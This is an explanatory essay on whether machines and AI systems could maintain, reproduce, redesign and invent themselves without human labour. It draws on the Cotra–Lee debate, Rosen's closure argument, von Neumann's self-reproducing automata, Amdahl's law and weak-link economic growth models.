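# Can machines maintain, redesign and invent themselves without human engineers?

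## What it would take for machines to do without people

No machine yet built, including the AI systems of 2026, can maintain, redesign or develop itself without human research and engineering. An AI model is a very large file of numbers that a company produces by training the model on data. It runs on specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. People designed the chips, built the data centres and chose the data, and they make repairs when something breaks. Some think machines will always depend on people in this way, some think they will for a long time, and others think the dependence is close to ending.

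The claim that machines can do without people covers at least five abilities, and a machine can have one without the others. A server, the kind of computer that fills a data centre, already operates well by itself. It answers requests, shifts work around and speeds up its fans when it gets hot, often for months with nobody touching it. It can't fully repair itself. When a disk fails, the server can report the fault and carry on from a spare copy of the data, but a technician has to replace the disk. Self-maintenance, in the full sense, means that a machine or a group of machines detects, repairs and replaces its own failing parts without human work, and the server only does the detecting. Copying would mean producing a second server from materials, which no server does. Redesigning would mean changing the plan, so that the next server does the same work on less power. Inventing means producing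 something new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person, such as the transistor, which did not come from tuning vacuum tubes. It includes choosing the problem and recognising the solution.

A system can have some of these abilities without others. Software that lays out circuits can improve a design but cannot make physical repairs, while a bacterium repairs and copies itself without planning.

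### From the mine to the trained model

Doing without people is harder for an AI system than for a single server, because an AI system needs the whole AI stack before it can run. The AI stack is everything needed to make and run AI: software, data, chips, chip factories, data centres, power, mines and transport.

To do without people, machines would have to take over a long chain of jobs that starts with mining. Miners dig quartz, copper and other materials, and mechanics maintain the digging machines. Plant operators turn quartz into very pure silicon and slice it into wafers. Engineers decide what each generation of chips should be good at, design the chips, and check the designs before they are made. In the chip factories, or fabs, lithography machines print the circuits on the wafers with light. Other firms build those machines, and fab staff install, adjust and repair them. Construction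 crews build the data centre, electricians wire it, and technicians replace what fails. Power station staff and line crews keep it supplied with electricity. Drivers and ships' crews move the parts between all these places. The work that most people think of as AI research comes after all this. Researchers choose the data, design experiments and decide which results to believe, and engineers watch over the training run and restart it when it goes wrong.

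Some of this labour is easy to overlook. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discussed much of it in a 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who has reported on robots and self-driving cars. Lee's examples included people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and people who squeeze through crawl spaces to connect it. Such jobs are also geographically scattered. If AI production depends on a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be there.

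Lee also pointed to tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled people use but have not written down. He thought it quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs. His reason was that thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things like the setting that keeps one particular machine from malfunctioning. This is a guess, and Lee conceded that he did not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

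Nobody seems to have counted the people who sustain today's AI. Cotra put the number at tens of millions, said that this too was a guess, and asked for someone to map the stack properly. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, observed that it is hard to separate the industries that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. A fab, for example, needs water, roads and a canteen.

### Copying a program and copying a computer

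Software still depends on people for its hardware, even though a program can copy itself in seconds. An AI system with access to another computer could start a second copy of itself there, but the number of computers in the world would stay the same. People mined the materials for that other machine, built it, plugged it in and are paying for its electricity.

In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what the fuller kind of reproduction requires. In his design, automaton A builds any machine from a description of it, and automaton B copies descriptions. A controller, C, first has A build the described machine, then has B copy the description, and finally puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. The three together form a machine, D. When D is given a description of itself, it builds another D that contains the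 same description, and so reproduces. A follows the description as instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

A program that copies its files does the work of B. It has no A.

Even von Neumann's complete design relies heavily on ready-made parts. He placed it in a reservoir where elementary parts float about in large numbers, and he reckoned that about a dozen kinds would do. How much such a machine achieves depends heavily on what counts as a part. If the parts are too large, he remarked in 1949, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". This happens if one calls an AI system self-reproducing and counts a finished computer among its parts.

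Historians distinguish logical self-reproduction, which happens in software, from physical self-reproduction. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *From Idea to Reality*, note that von Neumann's architecture left out fuel and energy and could not maintain itself, so outside damage could easily stop it. He had meant to develop more lifelike models, but when he died in 1957 he had worked out only the simplest in detail, a grid of cells on paper. A simplified version first ran on a computer in 1995. His proof therefore removes a logical obstacle to machines that reproduce themselves, but it does not solve the practical problems of mining materials, supplying power and making repairs.

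### Butler's steam engines

People noticed that machines depend on them long before there were computers. The best-known early statement is by the English writer Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains three chapters called "The Book of the Machines". He first made the argument nine years earlier, while farming sheep in New Zealand, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a pseudonymous letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. He wrote that machines were developing so fast that they would one day be the superior race, but that they would still need people to feed them, to set them right when they were sick and to help bring forth their young. If every other animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade were impossible, he argued, the loss of human life would be fearful, and if mankind were to cease, "the machines would be as badly off or even worse".

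Butler was of two minds about whether this would last. In one sentence of the letter the reproduction of machines remains always in human hands. A few lines later he allows that machines may in the end develop reproductive organs of their own, because people have an interest in bringing that about. (His remedy was to destroy every machine at once.)

Taylor and Dorin's *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes how Butler went further in his novel, dropping the assumption that a machine must make a complete copy of itself without help. He compared a complicated machine to a city or society and suggested that most machines were systematically produced by other machines. He also pointed out that some flowers cannot reproduce without bees, yet nobody says they have no reproductive system. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows how machines depend on people, since those flowers would die out without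 bees. In 1879 the novelist George Eliot had a narrator look ahead to machines with "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction", which is still a fair short list of what machines lack.

### Self-sufficient AI

Butler's thought experiment has come back in almost the same form. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" to replace "artificial general intelligence", which people apply loosely to very different systems. Self-sufficient AI is a set of AI systems, together with the physical infrastructure that makes and runs them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

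The definition covers all five abilities. Cotra argues that, to avoid powering down, the AI systems would have to operate robots that maintain the power supply, the buildings and the chips. To multiply, they could at first make their code more efficient and fit more copies on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips and build new data centres and power stations. To keep multiplying, they would have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran out, and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry. This last stage would require new science. She thinks today's systems clearly lack the necessary abilities.

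Capability alone would not be enough, either. AI systems might be able to run a power station through robots while people still ran it because nobody had switched it over. If everyone died the next day, the systems might not get the robots built and in place before the grid failed. Cotra considers it an advantage of her definition that it requires more than capability. She expects companies to automate their part of the stack soon after they can, and anyone who expects otherwise disagrees with her about what will happen rather than about the definition. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd tasks, and no one knows how replaceable those people are.

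### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a late milestone. Cotra's newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* sets out three thresholds on the way to it, which apply to any sector of the economy. To state them, let Y(P, M) be a sector's output with both people and machines at work, Y(0, M) its output if the people stopped, and Y(P, 0) its output if the machines stopped.

- Adequacy: Y(0, M) > 0. Machines can make some progress alone, however slow.
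- Parity: Y(0, M) > Y(P, 0). Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: Y(0, M) > Y(P, M). Removing the people would raise output.

Cotra uses farming as an example. Without tractors, seed drills and harvesters, yields would fall by well over 90 per cent, so machinery multiplies a farm's output more than tenfold. Without people, output would fall by 100 per cent, because the machines would sit idle. The two losses add up to far more than 100 per cent because people and machines need each other. Farming has therefore not reached adequacy, even after centuries of mechanisation. In chess, by contrast, a person who teams up with a strong program contributes nothing, and can still draw against another program by accepting every move the partner suggests.

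The same arithmetic applies to reports of how much AI speeds up research. Labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it, compares Y(P, M) with Y(P, 0). It can grow very large while Y(0, M) stays at zero.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI production covers chips, fabs, equipment makers, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. She doubts that AI research has reached adequacy. If large teams of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) replaced all the human researchers and engineers, she thinks the agents would get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she is not sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still advance the field a little over some years. If AI research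 did reach adequacy, people probably wouldn't know at the time, because no company would hand its research to systems that could only just do it.

She thinks AI production is further off. It is the sector that bears most directly on self-sufficiency, because even an AI system that did brilliant research would stop running if the people who made and powered its chips stopped working.

### Weak and strong recursion

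Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to make better AI, which then helps to make still better AI. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and works at OpenAI, distinguished two very different forms of it in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional* in November 2026. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more or better versions of itself, but people still direct the work. This is common. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, for example, and railways carried the rails for further railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. As far as Ball knows, that has never happened. Humans don't do it either, since each generation passes on what it has learned but does not design better brains for its children.

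Ball distinguishes weak from strong recursion by who specifies the tasks. If an AI system finishes in an hour what used to take a week, but a researcher chose the task and a manager chose the goal behind it, the recursion is weak. He expects that weak recursion may still bring faster progress than any so far. He finds ample evidence of it in what the leading companies have made public, and almost none of strong recursion. A sceptic might answer that the distinction will become less clear as people hand over larger and vaguer tasks, and that a manager who approves whatever plan the system proposes is directing very little.

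Strong recursion and adequacy in AI research are closely related, but strong recursion concerns what machines are actually doing, while adequacy concerns what they could do if people stepped aside. Neither requires machines to make chips.

### Where the positions part

Three positions on machines' dependence on people have serious defenders. The first is that machines cannot originate anything or fully sustain themselves, a view with roots in Ada Lovelace's 1843 remarks on Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine. The second, roughly Lee's, is that machines will take over most of nearly every job, but people will still be needed for the last part. The third, closer to Cotra's, is that AI systems will become good enough at research to replace human researchers, and will then solve the physical problems too. This view goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an "ultraintelligent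 machine".

They part on four questions of fact:

- Does AI already invent, or does it only rearrange what people have given it?
- Can it do the research that produces its successor, including the choice of what to work on?
- Can it design its own hardware, and also make it?
- Can machines keep their buildings, power supplies and robots in working order with nobody there to help?

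## The view that machines cannot originate or fully sustain themselves

Some people think machines will always depend on human beings, no matter how much engineering improves. They rely on two main arguments. The older one, which goes back to Ada Lovelace, is that a machine does what people have ordered it to do, so anything new in its output came from them. The other comes from the mathematical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that an organism makes all the components that build and repair it, while a machine always needs something outside itself to repair it.

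### Lovelace's engine and Turing's surprises

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace translated Luigi Menabrea's article on the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the long notes she added, *Notes by the Translator*, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and it could follow an analysis but not anticipate a new mathematical truth.

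Her remark was narrower than people have since taken it to be. She was describing one engine, which existed mostly on paper, and she did not claim that no machine could ever originate anything. She also did not define "originate". In an earlier note, she allowed that the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a form it could use. She would presumably have credited the music to whoever supplied the rules. But a human pupil also composes by rules that a teacher supplied, and she gave no way to distinguish the two cases.

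Alan Turing, whose theory of computation underlies the modern computer, gave the best-known reply in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to expect originality from machines, but did not show that they can't have it. He answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not simply grow from what others taught them. He then considered a version he found easier to test, that a machine can never surprise anyone. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote. He said this was mostly because he had done his own calculations hastily. He thought that people who deny machines can surprise us assume that anyone who grasps a fact also grasps all its consequences at once. But someone can write down the rules of chess without having worked out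 the best opening.

Turing foresaw the retort that the surprise happens in his own head and is no credit to the machine. He set it aside as a return to the argument about consciousness, which he had dealt with separately. The retort is stronger than he allowed. A broken thermometer can surprise its owner without inventing anything. Surprise shows that the maker did not foresee an output, but invention also requires that the output be useful and that someone or something recognise it as useful.

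His proposal for learning machines is a better answer. He suggested that engineers could build something like a child's mind and teach it, partly with rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. The teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it. People could then order a machine to do things they do not know how to do themselves. This fits today's AI models quite well, since engineers set up the training but do not write the rules that it produces.

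Turing's scheme still involves people. He compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. So a learning machine might go beyond what its teacher knows and still rely on a person to decide which changes are improvements. Whether AI can now make those decisions is an empirical question.

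### Who repairs the repairer?

Rosen developed his argument from the late 1950s and gave it its best-known form in *Life Itself* (1991). It begins with the formula b = f(a), where a is a material and f is whatever turns it into b. Rosen thought the question "why b?" had two good answers, a and f. He borrowed Aristotle's terms and called a the material cause and f the efficient cause. In a bakery, for example, flour is a material cause of the bread and the baker is an efficient cause. One can then ask "why f?" In physics f is often just a law of nature, but an organism makes its own f, so the answer lies inside the organism.

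Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out Rosen's scheme, the metabolism-repair system, as three equations:

1. Metabolism: B = f(A). The organism takes in materials and energy, A, and turns them into a network of chemical products, B. The efficient cause f is roughly the enzymes that speed up the reactions, together with the cell membrane and other features that keep them going.
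2. Repair: f = Φ(B). A second function, Φ, uses the products B to make new f.
3. Replication: Φ = B(f). The products B also act as a function, which uses f to make new Φ.

The second equation is there because enzymes don't last. They break down, and growth dilutes them, as *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) explains, so the cell has to keep replacing them. But whatever does the replacing breaks down too. If Φ renews f, something must renew Φ, something else must renew that, and so on without end. Rosen's way out was to have B, which the first equation already produces, do the job of renewing Φ. The chain of repairers then bends round into a circle. ("Replication" is a confusing name here, because it means making the repairer and has nothing to do with having offspring.)

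Rosen called this closure to efficient causation. The organism is open to materials, since it takes in food, but nothing outside it has to make the components that build it. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) accepts that such components can renew one another, but disputes Rosen's view that the third equation follows from the structure of the first two. The paper treats that equation as a reasonable assumption about living things.

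A computer's hardware turns input into output, but the output does not rebuild the hardware. An engineer could add a robot to replace worn components, but the robot would wear out too. A second robot could repair the first, but it would also wear out, and each robot added this way would still leave at least one machine with nothing to repair it.

*A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (Chu and Ho, 2006) reconstructs Rosen's proof that a machine cannot renew all of its own components by having one of them do two jobs, as B does in the organism. Suppose that f makes B and also renews the repairer Φ. Rosen held that every function in a machine belongs to a definite part of it, so f must consist of two parts, one for each job. Both parts need renewing, so Φ must also consist of two parts, and at least one of those has nothing to renew it. Dividing the parts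 again leaves another part with nothing to renew it. Rosen concluded that a system that renews all of its own components cannot be a machine, and that no computer can fully simulate it.

### Three programs that write one another

Mossio and his co-authors answered the claim about computers by solving the equations. They used the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s and that underlies programming languages such as LISP. It suits Rosen's scheme because the same expression can be a function in one place and the thing a function acts on in another. Writing fA for "f applied to A", the three equations become

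fA = B,  ΦB = f,  Bf = Φ.

Substituting the first and third into the second gives

((fA)f)(fA) = f.

The unknown f now appears on both sides of the equation. Let G be the operation that takes any x and returns ((xA)x)(xA). We then need an f such that Gf = f. The lambda calculus has a standard operator for this, Y, which satisfies G(YG) = YG. So f = YG is a solution, and B and Φ follow from it. In programming terms, f outputs a program B, which outputs a program Φ, which outputs f again. Mossio and colleagues call this circularity quite ordinary.

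Part of the disagreement may arise because a program that loops can run forever. *Closing the Loop* (2024) quotes Rosen's definition of "simulable", which requires a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) to halt after finitely many steps with the answer on its tape. Mossio and colleagues grant that Rosen's proof might be formally correct if only programs that halt count as computing. They think this condition is too narrow, since the theory of computation routinely deals with programs that never halt.

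They also concede that no Turing machine anyone has built produces its own reading head, which matters more for machines that must run without people. Three programs can rewrite one another on a server for years, but a technician still has to replace a failed fan. They solved a set of equations, not the problem of upkeep, and they say their solution need not resemble any real metabolism. They also allow that a full model of life may not be computable, for reasons such as the chaotic chemistry inside a cell.

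Chu and Ho challenged the assumption in Rosen's proof that each function belongs to a definite part. They imagined a machine running in one half of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules, while the other half is idle. They then imagined the same machine running in the other half instead. A cell that helps carry out a function in the first case doesn't do so in the second, although the list of cells describing the whole grid is the same. What a part does therefore depends on what surrounds it. If the assumption fails even for ordinary machines, it can't be what separates machines from organisms. The objection seems sound, and it leaves Rosen's conclusion without a proof.

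Wells (2006), in *In defense of mechanism*, broke Rosen's reasoning into eighteen steps and rejected several of them, including the premise that software can never change hardware. Wells argued that a machine's components constantly act on each other, so closed loops of causes are part of what a machine is. Components do affect each other, as a thermostat and a heater do, but Rosen made a stronger claim, about whether they can make each other.

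### What Rosen's defenders keep

Rosen's former student A. H. Louie declared Chu and Ho's objection "null and void", and Chu and Ho examined his reasons in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* (2007). Louie and other defenders also argued that Rosen's circle is impredicative, meaning it defines a thing by referring to a collection that already includes the thing, and that no algorithm can handle such definitions. Mossio and colleagues replied that the circle is merely recursive, and that some impredicative systems are computable and serve as foundations for programming languages. Two of the defenders, Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, later accepted that impredicative definitions need not be uncomputable.

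*Closing the Loop* defends Rosen more mildly, arguing that critics have often misread him, partly because his ideas changed abruptly and partly because he never used the word "computable" in his 1991 book. It says his point was that step-by-step models of computation can't capture self-reference. The two camps have moved closer together. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) presents the lambda-calculus solution as part of a rigorous theory that would support Rosen's ideas rather than refute them.

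Defenders of this view are right that simulating a thing is different from having it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) uses this distinction in a related argument about consciousness, with the example that a weather model that correctly forecasts a storm is not a storm. Similarly, a simulated repair mends nothing, but this does not count against a robot that replaces a real part. Bishop and Nasuto also leave open the possibility that an artificial system with the right physical organisation could be conscious.

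Rosen's position was also less sweeping than its reputation. Louie stressed that Rosen called life uncomputable but never called artificial life impossible, and *Integral Biomathics* quotes Rosen granting in *Life Itself* that inanimate systems can show any property an organism has. If two robots could each rebuild the other from a supply of components, they would form a short circle of makers. A follower of Rosen could argue that such a pair is no longer a machine in his technical sense, but this would save the theorem only by giving engineers no reason to worry about it.

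### Using the description twice

John von Neumann's automaton of 1948, with its constructor A, copier B and controller C, avoids a similar regress. Let φ(X) stand for the description of any machine X. Given φ(X), the automaton produces X with a description of its own:

(A + B + C) + φ(X) → X + φ(X).

X can be any machine, including A + B + C itself:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

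The right side is now the same as the machine that began the process, which carries on working.

Without the copier, the machine's description would also have to explain how to build the description itself. Suppose that building A, B and C takes 1,000 lines of instructions, and that explaining how to build the description takes one more line for each line it contains. A description n lines long would then need 1,000 + n lines, which is impossible for any finite n. With a copier, 1,000 lines are enough, because the machine can follow the instructions and then copy them, just as a cook can follow a recipe and then photocopy it for a friend. Cells also use their DNA in both ways, as instructions for making proteins and as text to copy before they divide. Von Neumann worked out the logic five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

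Rosen objected that von Neumann's construction confuses hardware with software. Wells rightly answers that von Neumann kept the two apart, treating the parts as hardware and the description as software. The design also ends the regress of makers, because each constructor builds the next.

Each machine still wears out, but the population can last if the machines build replacements fast enough. If each machine builds an average of 1.1 working successors, 1,000 machines become about 2,600 after ten generations. With an average of 0.9, they fall to about 350.

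No known logical principle prevents machines from reproducing themselves, as long as something supplies the parts and energy. Whether a real factory could make its own parts is an engineering question.

### Majority votes and spare parts

Machines have more time to make replacements if they fail less often, and von Neumann worked on that too. In lectures in 1952 he asked how to get reliable results from unreliable components. One of his methods was to run several copies of the same process and take the majority answer. With three copies, the answer is wrong only if at least two of them fail. If each copy fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the device that counts the votes is perfect, the chance of a wrong answer is

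3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 1 per cent this comes to about 0.03 per cent, which is more than thirty times better than a single copy.

If the voting device errs 1 per cent of the time, the final answer is wrong about 1.03 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with one copy and no vote. Von Neumann allowed for voter errors and found that if each voter errs at least one time in six, repeated voting can't stop the output from gradually becoming as unreliable as a coin toss. The copies can also fail together, for example if they share a power cable or a design flaw. Even with a perfect voter, a shared fault with a probability of 0.1 per cent would raise the error rate from 0.03 to about 0.13 per cent.

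Voting also works less well as time passes. Suppose each unit has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down in any given month, a broken unit stays broken until something replaces it, and the voter is perfect. The chance that the system has failed by a given time is then as follows.

| Time | One unit | Three units, no replacements | Three units, broken ones replaced monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
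| 1 year | 11% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 5 years 9 months | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 10 years | 70% | 78% | 3.5% |

Without replacements, three units are more reliable than one for a little under six years. After that they are less reliable, because the vote needs two working units. A system that can run on any one working unit does better, but adding more units soon helps very little. At a constant breakdown rate, four units last on average about twice as long as one, and lasting ten times as long takes more than 12,000 units.

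A system needs far fewer units if broken ones are replaced. With monthly replacement, a set of three uses an average of 3.6 spares in ten years, so ten spares would last about 28 years. Redundancy allows time for repairs, but something still has to find each broken unit, remove it and fit a new one, and make more units when the spares run out.

### Who writes a better description?

Von Neumann's scheme allows for improvement as well as copying. Give the automaton a description of itself plus some extra device F, which it does not yet have:

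(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + F) → (A + B + C + F) + φ(A + B + C + F).

The offspring has F, which its parent lacked, and all later generations will have it. A machine can therefore make something more complicated than itself. Von Neumann thought that this is possible only above a certain level of complexity, and that machines below it can make only simpler machines. He also compared random changes in the description to mutations. A change to the instructions for A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, while a change to the instructions for F can give it a new trait and leave it able to reproduce.

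But the equation does not provide the design of F. Someone has to write it, or chance has to produce it, with a great many failures eliminated along the way. Evolution had billions of years and could continue even though most of its attempts failed, but chip factories are too expensive to improve that way.

A popular account of Rosen's ideas on Big Think makes the related point that even if a machine could fix itself, a person would have come up with the plan. That is true of every machine so far, but it doesn't settle whether the machine will need its author again. No bacterium wrote its own genome, yet bacteria keep going without an author. A machine will need a new plan if, say, an ore runs out or a new kind of fault appears and the old plan no longer works. Lovelace's doubt still applies at that point, and neither Rosen's theorem nor von Neumann's construction settles whether a machine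 could write the new plan.

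## The view that people will stay necessary for the last part of the work

Many people who see no barrier in principle still expect machines to need human workers for decades. They accept that a robot could one day replace a failed fan or restart a chip factory. But they expect most of each job to be automated quickly and the rest slowly, and machines will depend on people until the rest is automated too. Unlike Rosen's theorem, this is a claim about engineering and costs, so events could prove it wrong.

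### The last one per cent

Lee argued for this view in his debate with Cotra. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a typical physical job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand by adding more machines and more people. His reason is cost. For most tasks, he said, a simple robot can already do about 90 per cent of the work, and it is cheaper, sturdier and easier to repair than a humanoid robot. The simple robot only needs somebody to put a box of parts next to it. A humanoid could fetch the box, but the factory would have to buy and maintain a much more complicated machine to save a few minutes of someone's time.

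The remaining tasks are also varied, and Lee's examples of cable work and mining showed that they are far apart. Cotra asked Lee about a halfway stage in which AI systems direct unskilled people through earpieces and head-mounted cameras. He thought this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably. But he rejected her suggestion that a few thousand people might be enough, and guessed that it would take tens of millions.

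Even if machines do almost all of the work, the small share left to people can require many workers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI stack runs on 100 million robots, each robot needs five hours of repairs a week, and other robots do 99 per cent of that work. People would still have to do the remaining five million hours a week, which is full-time work for 125,000 people, and they would have to live near the robots.

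### From a working prototype to a cheap fleet

Lee, who gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, bases much of his caution on two products he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee couldn't say exactly why, but since the hardware needed no major breakthrough, he suspected a mixture of reliability problems, the human labour of upkeep, and thin profit margins.

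Lee's other example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. He said its software already handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years earlier, and people tried to extrapolate to the date when it would reach 99.99 per cent, which means cutting failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000. That date proved very hard to predict. In his view, Waymo now basically has working technology, but it still needs years to build up its fleet and get regulators' approval.

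Lee thinks humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Nobody will buy a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week, however clever its software is. Once someone builds a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

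Two cases are a small sample, and some products spread much faster. Smartphones reached billions of people in about a decade, but a phone doesn't have to cross a road or lift anything, and a broken one doesn't block the pavement while it waits for repair. Cotra asked whether, once everyone agreed that a robot's body was good enough, one could extrapolate from production that doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall quite predictably once production takes off, but he thought repairs were a separate problem that a growing fleet would not solve automatically.

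### What a slow five per cent does to a fast job

Suppose a technician needs 100 minutes to repair a machine, and a robot takes over steps that account for 95 of those minutes. Even if the robot did its steps instantly, the technician would still need 5 minutes for the rest, so speeding up the robot can make the repair at most 20 times faster. If the robot is ten times faster than the technician, its steps take 9.5 minutes and the whole repair takes 14.5, which is about 6.9 times faster than before.

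In general, if a is the automated share of the original time and s is how many times faster the machine does that share, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share automated | Machine 10 times faster | Machine 100 times faster | Machine instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
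| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | no limit |

The faster machines get, the more it matters whether a person still has to do the last few per cent of the work. If machines work at ten times human speed, going from 95 to 100 per cent automation raises the overall speed-up from 6.9 to 10 times. At a hundred times human speed, the same change raises it from 16.8 to 100 times.

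The formula limits the speed of a single job, but a company that wants more repairs can hire more technicians and run many jobs at once. Even a twentyfold gain would transform most industries.

### Weak links

Economists apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a model in which every task is a weak link, meaning that production needs some of it and a shortage of it holds back everything else. In its simplest form, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, as follows:

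Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1.

The number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …),

which is the technician's arithmetic again. If Yᵢ is the number of times an hour that someone can do a step, 1/Yᵢ is how long the step takes, and the times add up. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, so in their economy plenty of one thing compensates even less for a shortage of another. For any σ below 1, if every task but one had unlimited output, total output would equal the output of the one that remained.

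The predicted gains are limited, even from infinite productivity. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy. If AI made it infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 2 per cent with σ at 0.5, and by less with σ at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put all the thinking work that people could do remotely on a computer at a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3. If 95 per cent of all tasks became infinitely productive, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 20 when σ is 0.5 and about 3.6 when σ is 0.3.

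These figures assume that nothing else changes. In practice, many of the people who lost their tasks would move to the remaining ones, and output would rise further. The ceiling also depends heavily on σ and disappears when σ reaches 1.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines take over every task, growth explodes. But when machines improve at the pace of the past in private business, the two futures look the same for about 75 years, and growth reaches only about 2.5 per cent by 2075. So slow growth over the next few decades would not show that the last tasks are permanent. In a second simulation, where machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some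 essential tasks still need people. (No real economy can have infinite income. The result means that growth in the model keeps speeding up without limit.)

The evidence behind the simulations is weaker than the mathematics. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how quickly past tasks were automated, a step they call "heroic", and they mark the draft as preliminary. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI optimists to how seriously economists take weak links. Jones accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very fast, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes. The dispute is over how soon the other tasks will follow. A critic in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30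 per cent by 2040, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

### Weak links in research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) argues that if AI automates most but not all of the steps in research, the remaining steps can prevent an explosion of growth. The argument starts from Baumol's cost disease, in which industries that become very productive, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that are hard to improve take up more of it. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". The paper extends this to the production of ideas, as The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes.

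Suppose a project takes four weeks, one for writing software and three for laboratory tests. If AI writes the software instantly, the project still takes three weeks.

Choosing what to do can also be a bottleneck. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If this decision takes a researcher only a minute, Amdahl's law implies that it hardly slows the project. But if machines can't make the decision, the project can't start without a person, so the machines aren't self-sufficient, however little time the decision takes.

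### Who sets the task, and who judges the result?

Dean Ball tests for strong recursion by asking who specifies the tasks. In Hyperdimensional, he applied this test to METR's report that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on "well-specified tasks", and he suspected that people had very often specified those tasks. He added that AI companies have enormously increased the computing power they use to run their models, which do much of the programming and analysis behind new models. The process therefore also depends on how much money the companies can raise.

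Ball asks where the tasks come from. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Much recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from training that rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. The check replaces a human judge, but only for tasks whose answers can be checked this way. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that calls every improvement loop "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". Something has to produce that signal and change it when it stops being useful.

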